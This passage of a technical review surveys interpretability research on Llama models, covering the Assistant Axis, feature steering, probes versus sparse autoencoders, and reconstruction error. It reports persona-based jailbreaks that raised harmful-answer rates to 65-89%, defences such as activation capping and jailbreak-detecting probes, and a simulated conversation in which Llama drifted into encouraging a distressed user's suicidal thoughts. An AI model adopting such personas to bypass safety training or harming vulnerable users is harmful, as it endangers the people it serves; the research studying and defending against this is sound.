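Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared 275 characters that a chat model can play, from consultant to ghost, in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They did not use an SAE. For each character, they wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the middle-layer residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers. This gave them one vector for each character, or two if the model sometimes played it only in part.

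They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these vectors differ most. In Llama, the ghost, the hermit and the bard lie towards one end of this direction, and the tutor, the reviewer and the consultant lie towards the other. The vector for the model's normal behaviour as an assistant is close to the tutors and consultants, at the very edge of the range. For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction that points much the same way. They subtracted the average activation over all fully played roles from the average activation of the normal assistant, and called the result the Assistant Axis.

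Lu and colleagues tested the effect of steering three models away from the assistant persona by telling each model that it was, say, a lawyer or a debugger and then asking who it was. Normally, the models took on these jobs but still described themselves as AI. When steered away from the assistant, Llama was the most likely of the three to claim another identity, and it claimed human and nonhuman identities about equally often. Under very strong steering, it wrote mystical, poetic prose.

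The axis also affects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a character likely to answer it. These produced harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant significantly reduced the rate.

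Constant steering changes every answer, including harmless ones. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the activation h falls below a floor τ along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length one, the floor is 5 and an activation's value along the axis is 3, the formula adds 2v to raise the value to 5. It leaves an activation with a value of 7 unchanged. In Llama, they applied this at layers 56 to 71 of 80, with the floor at the 25th percentile of the recorded values. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these tests, so the reduction on new kinds of jailbreak may be smaller.

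This is good evidence at the intervention level that the direction affects which character Llama plays. The direction does not measure harmfulness, because angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demons gave more harmful answers. Chat training did not create all of it. Llama 3.3 has no public base version, so Lu and colleagues took the direction from the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B and steered the base version with it. Steering made the base model more likely to complete "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to mention a religious purpose.

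A model's position on the axis can change without a jailbreak. All three models stayed near the assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping prevented the worst of this.

### Languages and grammar

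The language a model answers in is one of the simpler properties to test by steering, because it is easy to check. Lamsiyah and colleagues report results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the CLaS-Bench benchmark. Steering with a direction computed from average activations at layer 20 scored 84.5 on a measure that combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer. Steering with an SAE at layer 25 scored 42.3.

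Grammar is a harder test because different languages express the same concept in different ways. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) asked whether Llama 3 8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, has one feature for a concept such as the plural or a separate one for each language. They trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the residual stream at layer 16. For each grammatical concept, such as gender, number or tense, they also trained a separate probe at that layer for each of up to 23 languages.

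For each probe, they then looked for the SAE features that most influenced its output. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated each feature's influence by multiplying how steeply the probe's score changes with the feature by how much the feature changes between contrasting inputs. They kept the top 32 features for each concept and language.

The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two lists of 32 features that share 21, for example, overlap by 49%. Two lists of that size drawn at random from the dictionary would share 0.03 features on average. Feature 22,860 was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that have grammatical gender.

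Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated the features shared by at least two languages, and the probes' accuracy fell to 61% on average, close to guessing. Ablating only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop. These results show where layer 16 holds the grammatical information the probes use, but not whether Llama would make grammatical mistakes without it.

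Brinkmann and colleagues intervened on Llama while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set a single feature to a multiple of its highest recorded value and kept the reconstruction error in place. This often changed the past tense to the present or a singular to a plural, and seldom affected other grammatical properties. For some concepts, changing one feature was not enough.

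Steering required adjusting the strength for each concept and language, usually to values that never occur naturally, and some of the outputs were nonsense. Some features that strongly affected the probes had little effect on what the model wrote. The evidence is therefore at the intervention level for the few features used in steering, and at the prediction level for the longer lists. Even a successful feature's label may be too narrow, because the lists for singular number and masculine gender share 40.6% of their features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of concepts.

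### Maps and calendars in Llama 2

Some of the best-known findings are about older models. Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) ran the names of about 40,000 places around the world through Llama 2, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes on it to predict latitude and longitude. It did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and trained similar probes to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when the *New York Times* ran a headline.

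They scored the probes on names not used in training with R², which works like explained variance. These are the results about 60% of the way through each model:

| What the probe predicts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
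| Release of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The linear probes' scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes hardly did better, so a linear probe is enough to read the information.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection to their own result, which is that Llama might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn from its training data where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre. This would produce a decent world map even if Llama did not represent where any country is.

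To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time during training and then tested the probe on that country. For each place, they measured the error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error for Llama 2 70B from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. With a New York borough left out, the error was 0.433, not much better than guessing. For dates, leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model itself had learned coordinates, since a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could produce the same pattern.

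For time, the researchers also intervened on a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B whose activation correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books (correlation 0.77). They gave the model sentences about a famous song, film and book that stopped after "was written in 19", and set the neuron to different values. In all three cases, this could change the decade the model predicted.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, returned to Llama 2 7B with a probe that does not assume the model represents time as a straight line. If a model stored years along a single direction, any linear function of the stored value would be highest for either the earliest or the latest year, so no later layer could pick out the 1980s with one linear step. A later layer could do this if the years were stored along a curve. For example, the years from 1950 to 2020 can be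 rescaled to a value t that runs from −1 to 1, with each year stored as the pair (t, t²). The function 1 − 4t², which is linear in the stored numbers, is then highest in 1985 and positive only from about 1968 to 2002.

Modell's probe searches for all the functions of the year that a linear reading can recover, and uses them to reconstruct the curve that represents time. At layer 16, this curve bends through several dimensions, and linear readings can roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s along it. A similar surface for places separates many US states. Adding vectors that follow the time curve changed the years the model gave for famous songs, films and books.

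Two different methods therefore give intervention-level evidence for time in Llama 2 7B, while the evidence for place is at the prediction level. If the objection about country membership is right, we would also expect directions that pick out single states, so Modell's surface doesn't settle how the model stores location. Neither study tested Llama 3.

### Names the model recognises

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They did most of the work on Gemma 2 and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with the SAEs from *Llama Scope*. They prompted the model for facts about roughly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown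 if it got all of them wrong.

The researchers scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for basketball players ranked low. In Llama, as in Gemma, the highest-ranked features were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested the top features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Llama's "unknown" feature was active on 76% of them and its "known" feature on 13.4%. In ordinary text, the features' correlations with how predictable a word is were close to zero, at 0.047 and 0.003. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the features merely respond to predictability, which is higher for famous names.

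The interventions had mixed results. Increasing the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refuse more questions for lack of information, and removing the feature's direction from the weights made the model refuse less often. Increasing the "known" feature should also have reduced refusals, but it did not in Llama and did so only slightly in Gemma 2 2B.

This study comes closer to describing a mechanism than the others do. Ferrando and colleagues traced how later attention heads in Gemma collect facts from the position of the name. In Llama, increasing the "unknown" feature reduced later heads' attention to the name significantly more than increasing any of ten random features did. Increasing the "known" feature raised attention to the name significantly more than seven out of ten random features did. These results suggest how the "unknown" feature might make recall fail,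 but changes in attention alone do not show that refusals arise this way.

A model can also lose access to facts it once knew. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 8B on question-and-answer sets with different proportions of facts new to the model. It answered 33.3% of the development questions correctly after training only on known facts, but 17.8% after training only on unknown ones.

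Using the *Llama Scope* SAE for the middle layer, the researchers looked for features whose average activation steadily rose or fell as the proportion of unknown facts increased. Steering the worst model with one of these features, number 21,682, raised its accuracy to 23.8%, recovering 6 of the 15.5 percentage points lost. The model trained on known facts also got about 78% of the recovered answers right. Steering with features that had not changed during fine-tuning mostly reduced accuracy. These results suggest that much of the lost knowledge was still in the weights.

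It is less clear what these features do. Feature 21,682 had become less active as the proportion of unknown facts rose, and the steering that worked best pushed it down further. If its decline had caused the forgetting, pushing it up should have helped. Neuronpedia's labels don't help much either. It associates features 10,007 and 20,649 with locations, but accuracy improved when Dimakopoulos and colleagues raised the first and lowered the second. They do not present these directions as the mechanism of forgetting, and the best steering strengths took the activations well past the levels found in either model.

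### Which findings have the best support

The table gives the highest level of evidence for each finding.

| Content | Model and layer | Tool | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of topics and behaviours | Llama 3.3 70B, intermediate | SAE | Label |
| Pirate speech | Llama 3.3 70B, intermediate | SAE | Intervention |
| Assistant persona | Llama 3.3 70B, middle and 56–71 | Averaged activations | Intervention |
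| Output language | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 20 and 25 | Averaged activations, SAE | Intervention |
| Gender, number and tense | Llama 3 8B, 16 | SAE and probes | Intervention, for a few features |
| Place | Llama 2 7B to 70B, several | Probes | Prediction |
| Time | Llama 2 7B, 16 and 19 | Probe, single neuron | Intervention |
| Known and unknown names | Llama 3.1 8B, middle layers | SAE | Intervention, with some evidence of mechanism |
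| Recall after fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, middle | SAE | Intervention |

Features for languages and speaking styles have the best support, partly because anyone who reads the output can see whether steering worked. The evidence for topics is weaker than it may seem. Experiments support features for geography and dates, but the biomedical, physics and programming clusters in Goodfire's map are identified only by their labels. These labels are probably roughly right, and they would be easy to test because a reader can tell whether a text is about physics.

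The labels for types of behaviour deserve less trust. For example, a feature that is active on evasive answers might respond to the evasion, to polite wording or to the kind of question that invites evasion. These are hard to tell apart because texts that activate the feature often contain all three. Labels about deception have the same problem, and a mistake there would matter more. None of the findings in the table fully reaches the mechanism level, the level researchers aim for when they study how Llama models do arithmetic.

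## Are sparse features more useful than simpler methods?

A company can prompt its chatbot to sound friendlier, or train an ordinary classifier to find phone numbers in user messages. Sparse features compete with these simpler methods, and the SAEs that produce them take a lot of compute to train. Goodfire tried to build a business on sparse features, and academic and industrial groups have compared them with the alternatives in controlled tests.

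### Ember and its end

In December 2024, three months after previewing it on Llama 3 8B, Goodfire launched Ember, an interface that let customers read and change SAE features in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Early users included the Japanese technology company Rakuten, the red-teaming company Haize Labs, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Customers could describe the behaviour they wanted in a short prompt, and Ember would suggest which features to change and by how much. Goodfire also built a jailbreak defence that strengthened a refusal feature whenever it detected a suspicious pattern.

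Another demonstration used Ember to classify the sentiment of financial texts. A decision tree based on three Llama 3.1 8B features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", was right 75% of the time. We would need the accuracy of a simple probe on the same texts to know whether the features helped.

Goodfire announced the free release of its SAEs for both models on January 10, 2025. It gave no reason in its February 2026 notice deprecating the demo and the interface, so the closure is not evidence for or against the features' usefulness.

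### Finding personal data for Rakuten

Rakuten went on to use SAE features in a live product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is the two companies' account of their own system. Rakuten wanted to detect and remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. The detector had to be cheap enough to run on every message and miss very little. It also had to learn from artificial examples, because Rakuten did not want to train it on users' personal data.

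In this system, Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model. An SAE with 32,768 features, which Goodfire trained on English and Japanese web text, encodes the residual stream after layer 12. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then uses the features to predict whether each token belongs to one of the four types of personal data.

Goodfire compared the SAE probes with probes on the raw activations and with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that it fine-tuned for the task. All were trained on synthetic data. On real messages, the SAE probes found more of the personal data than the raw-activation probes did. DeBERTa did as well as the SAE probes when a detection had to match an item's boundaries exactly, and better when it only had to cover half of the item's tokens.

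Goodfire's most impressive numbers compare its SAE probe with prompted models, not with ordinary probes. The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when prompted to find the data. (F1 combines the share of items found with the share of detections that are correct.) This is good evidence for reading a model's activations, but ordinary probes read them too. Goodfire estimates that its probe costs a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy, but says that ordinary probes would save as much. Goodfire's marketing page lists the smaller saving as 15-fold instead of tenfold.

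Goodfire was surprised that the SAE probes did better than ordinary probes, since most earlier studies had found the opposite. It suggested several reasons: the change from artificial to real messages may have been unusually large, its SAE was narrower than most, and the task was to classify single tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. In a separate comparison by language, which used other SAEs for some of the tests, the SAE probes had no advantage on English text. The result may therefore not carry over even to similar tasks. The show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 podcast with two Goodfire employees, list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

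Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning a small model is the better choice in some settings, but argues that once Llama is running alongside the main model, each additional probe adds almost no overhead and leaves the existing probes unchanged.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, but not on Llama. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for that layer's SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers.

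The simplest competitor was difference in means. It averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts one average from the other, which gives a direction to add during steering. A language model then rated the steered answers 0, 1 or 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings a, b and c into one score:

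score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. So a method can't score well by making the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence while ignoring the question.

Prompting averaged 0.894, difference in means 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, scored 0.615. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. It scored 0.543, so steering along one direction can work much better than it did with SAE features.

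Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, using AUROC, the probability that a random text containing the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Difference in means scored 0.942, while the SAE feature with the matching label scored only 0.695. When they ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated example answers with the concept from those without it, the SAE score rose to 0.917. Poor labels or poor matches between labels and features therefore account for about 90% of the gap. But the SAE barely beat a classifier that only counted words, which scored 0.914. Picking features from the examples also didn't improve steering, where the score was 0.157.

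In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better steering from the Gemma 2 9B SAEs by choosing features differently. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts by topic. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of tokens on which the feature was active. They dropped features with little direct effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one.

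On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. The chosen features also steered better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen used the original Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement did not come only from better wording. However, the test covers only concepts for which they found a good feature, and prompting also scored higher on these simpler topics. The method also needs labelled texts, so it loses one of the main attractions of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

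### Steering Llama towards another language

In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. They took 70 English questions from an existing collection and translated them into 31 other languages. A plain direction scored 84.5 out of 100, while an SAE-based one scored 42.3. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and a rating of their relevance.

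Here difference in means beat prompting, which scored 67.7. Llama sometimes failed to follow the prompt, for example by answering a Russian question in Russian when told to respond in English. But prompting did better for some languages that are less common online, such as Georgian (80.3 against 32.9) and Maltese (68.7 against 15.6).

The SAE version subtracts average feature coefficients instead of average activations and then decodes the result, so it steers with many features at once. It is closely related to the plain version. Every activation is its reconstruction plus an error, h = W_dec z + b_dec + e. If bars stand for averages, the difference between languages A and B is

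h̄_A − h̄_B = W_dec(z̄_A − z̄_B) + (ē_A − ē_B)

The left side is the plain direction, and the first term on the right is the SAE direction. The two would be the same if the SAE were perfect, because the error term would be zero. Otherwise, the SAE direction lacks whatever the average errors contain about the language. Gurgurov and colleagues also suggest reconstruction error as a cause of the gap, along with SAE training data that covered some languages poorly. The SAE direction scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese, where the plain direction scored 84.6.

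Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that this comparison cannot show that the SAE caused the gap, because the available layers and the selection of settings differed between the methods. The choice of layers is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Although SAEs existed for only five of the model's 32 layers, those five included layer 20, where the plain direction worked best, and the SAE version did better at layer 25. The steering strength might matter more. The SAE version did best at 15, the highest strength that Gurgurov and colleagues list for it, so a higher one could have worked better.

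| Method | AxBench: detection (Gemma 2, guessing = 0.5) | AxBench: steering (Gemma 2, 0 to 2) | CLaS-Bench: output language (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 67.7 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 84.5 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 48.6 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | – |
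| SAE, difference over all features | – | – | 42.3 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but steered badly. To see how this can happen, suppose the first number in an activation contains a concept plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Difference in means gives (1, 0), because only the first number differs on average. Steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar point about SAEs, so they treat the decoder's directions, not the encoder's, as what the features represent.

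### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. Their main results are for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and they replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from *Llama Scope*. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers. Five other kinds of probe, including logistic regression, used the raw activations.

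Someone who tries enough SAE probes will find a few that beat other methods by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every method on validation data and keeps the best one for each task, then measured whether including SAE probes improved her results on separate test data. With plenty of training data, she would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average test score would be slightly lower than without SAE probes.

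The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when the training data were poor, so they cut the number of examples to as few as two, made one answer as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions, and they did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

A Gemma 2 9B feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase, a limitation the label did not indicate.

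Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make SAEs look better. When all the probes saw only the last token, SAE probes beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text while the others still saw only the last token. Once the other probes could also combine information from several tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

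Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released Gemma Scope, the SAEs used in these Gemma experiments. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), the team tested SAEs on a safety-relevant task, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on requests disguised with certain jailbreaks and tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful.

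A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 AUROC on the new data. No single SAE feature matched it, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chats. Probes that used five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but got worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAEs had lost some of the relevant information. On familiar test data, a probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on the new data it scored 0.048 lower.

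The team gave SAE research a lower priority after this experiment, but also because other groups had reported failures in steering, in removing dangerous knowledge and in detecting deception, and the few clear successes were on rather narrow tasks. Smith and colleagues thought that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find tasks on which they beat the alternatives. They still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour, and did not rule out that SAEs could improve. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B and found that newer ones made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

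Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed the conclusion in the comments. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better probes, because nobody had shown that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. In his view, the experiment tested that assumption, not whether SAEs break activations down correctly. The DeepMind team was also no longer sure that an ideal SAE should give better probes. Marks's objection is a good reason not to treat probing as a test of whether features are real, but the linear probe is still the better choice for detecting harmful requests.

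### Why a simple probe can win

A probe is trained on labelled examples of what it has to detect, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so it may have no single feature for "harmful request", or one that covers only part of the idea. An SAE also discards information. Suppose it describes two activations, (1.3, 1.5) and (1.076, 1.668), with one feature that points along (0.6, 0.8). Both get a coefficient of 1.98, so a classifier that uses only the coefficient can't distinguish them. A probe on the original activations with weights (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.14 for the first and −0.14 for the second.

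An SAE probe could still do better if ignoring irrelevant details helped it more than losing information hurt it, which may have happened with Rakuten's messages. For steering, the strongest alternative to SAEs is usually prompting, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and with a plain direction when the goal is to control a model's output through its activations. They see a better case for SAEs when researchers want to use the same set of features to study many different questions.

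### Finding what nobody thought to label

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs in *Position*, arguing that the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. In AxBench and the probing studies, researchers name a concept first and then detect it or steer towards it. Researchers can't train a probe until someone has thought of the concept, but an SAE produces a list of candidates without a concept being specified in advance, and they can search that list for those that answer their question.

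Peng and colleagues' main example is a method for generating hypotheses about collections of text. Researchers train an SAE on representations of news headlines, for instance, and look for features that predict how many readers click, such as protests, economic inequality and direct requests. They also search speeches to the US Congress for concepts that predict the speaker's party. These are useful discoveries about headlines and speeches, but they don't require the features to match anything a language model uses when it writes. Their other example is Anthropic's work on the concepts that Claude uses when it adds numbers or plans a rhyme. This is closer to the original purpose of SAEs, although Claude's weights are closed.

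The search in Llama 3.1 8B for features connected with forgotten facts also fits this description, because the researchers did not name a concept in advance. They found useful features but did not clearly establish what those features mean.

The probing studies also contain some support for Peng and colleagues. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the main tests. These corrections probably helped the linear probe too, so its near-perfect score is partly due to the SAEs.

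Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. Another feature led them to grammatical errors in sentences that a well-known dataset labels as correct. However, they could reach both conclusions with logistic regression. They found the full-stop problem by running the logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

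SAEs can therefore reveal things that researchers had not thought to look for, but there is much less evidence that they do this better than simpler methods. A fair test would give another group the same data and time, but with a clustering algorithm or a language model that reads the texts instead of an SAE. In one of Anthropic's auditing exercises, searching the training data by meaning was a strong competitor. SAEs have a practical advantage where someone has already trained and labelled them, as with Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia, because a researcher can start searching at once.

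Marks believes discovery accounts for only about a third of interpretability's value. He puts more weight on cases in which researchers know the concept but can't collect examples that isolate it. He and his colleagues had worked on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They identified the features related to gender by reading what activated them, then removed those features. This required no data that separated gender from profession, which a linear probe for gender would have needed. But deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, and Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will succeed on harder problems.

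## How much of a model do the features leave out?

A search through an SAE's features can only find what the SAE has captured. The rest ends up in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, which has no features or labels and which researchers call the SAE's dark matter. The size of this error doesn't measure everything that is missing, because a feature can also stay inactive when its concept is present, and an SAE for one layer leaves out all the other layers.

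### What the reconstructions lose

For the residual stream after layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, *Llama Scope* reports explained variance between about 0.64 and 0.76, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. A score of 0.73, for example, leaves an error with 27% of the activation's squared length, which makes the error 52% as long as the activation. The scores would be lower if *Llama Scope* measured variance around the average activation. The problem also occurs in other models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports explained variance of at least 65% for Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which has 34 million features.

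The model's loss measures the effect on its predictions. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, in nats. When *Llama Scope* replaced the layer 15 activations with reconstructions from its wider SAE, the loss rose by 0.162 nats, so the correct token typically got about 15% less probability. At layer 23, the loss rose by about 0.3 nats or more, which corresponds to a drop of at least 26%.

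The same kind of result can look much better on another scale. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) evaluated SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with an average L0 of 69. Averaged over all layers, they explained 77.6% of the variance but recovered 98.3% of the loss. On the loss scale, replacing the activations with zeros counts as 0%. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, a score of 98.3% would leave an increase of 0.17 nats.

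An SAE with a small error can also omit something important, because training gives more weight to directions with high variance, whether or not the model relies on them. Suppose the first number in an activation is usually around 10 or −10 but no later layer uses it, while the second is 0.5 or −0.5 and determines whether the model answers yes or no. The variances are about 100 and 0.25, so an SAE that reproduces only the first number explains about 99.75% of the variance but omits the number that determines the answer.

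Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in a closed model, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They split a concept's direction into a small part, built from a few directions that promote particular output words, and a remainder. The small part typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. In one task, when they replaced the small part with that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder instead. They did not test how much of the small part an SAE would reproduce.

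Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much inserting one SAE lowers a model's score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge with four options per question. Gemma 2 2B fell from 49.3% to 44.2%, losing about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The 9B model fell from 70.0% to 64.2%, but the 27B model lost only 1.2 points.

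The damage is far greater when several layers run on reconstructions at once. With *Llama Scope* SAEs after layers 10, 20 and 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the loss was 3.55 nats. With five SAEs it was almost 10, worse than a model that ignores the context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. Assigning equal probability to every token in Llama's vocabulary would give 11.8. A likely reason is that each later SAE receives activations that the earlier ones have distorted. Researchers who trace a computation through several layers have therefore usually added the reconstruction errors back, which leaves part of the computation unexplained.

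Some of the lost performance is easy to recover. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final phase in which the SAE also learns to preserve the model's output probabilities. This cut the increase in loss by 20% to 50%. Chen and colleagues left the SAEs unchanged and fine-tuned the language model around them, which cut the increase by 30% to 55% for Gemma 2 and lowered the loss of Llama with seven SAEs from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. Karvonen found that the gains from such methods are not additive, so the methods probably correct the same simple error. A drawback of fine-tuning the language model is that the researcher then studies a slightly different model.

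### What the error is made of

If the error consisted only of features the SAE had not yet learned, a wide enough SAE would remove it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) investigates this by measuring how well a linear formula can predict the error from the original activation.

Error that a linear formula can predict from the activation suggests missing features, while the rest suggests mistakes that the SAE itself introduces. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has no feature for the second. Its error is (0, 1.5) for the activation (1.3, 1.5) and (0, 0.4) for (1.3, 0.4). A linear formula predicts this perfectly by copying the second number and dropping the first. Now suppose the SAE has a feature for the second number but sets every score below 1.6 to zero. A value of 1.5 leaves an error of 1.5, while a value of 1.7 leaves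 none, and no linear formula can reproduce that jump.

Engels and colleagues fitted the formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. For SAEs of different widths and L0 on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it predicted the error with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72. They summarise this as about half of the error, although R² here is averaged over dimensions, so it isn't exactly a share of the total. The formula predicted less of the error for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0.

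The size of the error was even easier to predict. In most layers of both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on the activation predicted the error's squared length with an R² of 0.8 to 0.95, though the probe did worse in the first and last few layers. In Gemma 2 9B, larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same as the SAEs got wider, provided that L0 did not change. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total:

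unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

This gives 0.31 for 16,384 features, 0.25 for 131,072 and 0.22 for about a million. Making the SAE 64 times wider removes less than a third of the error, and by extrapolation no width would bring it below 0.186. That floor is for one kind of SAE at one L0 and is not a proven limit. The unpredictable part was lower at a higher L0, and in some other layers it also seemed to fall slightly with width. *Llama Scope* offers only two widths and one L0 per layer, so Engels and colleagues could not repeat this analysis on Llama.

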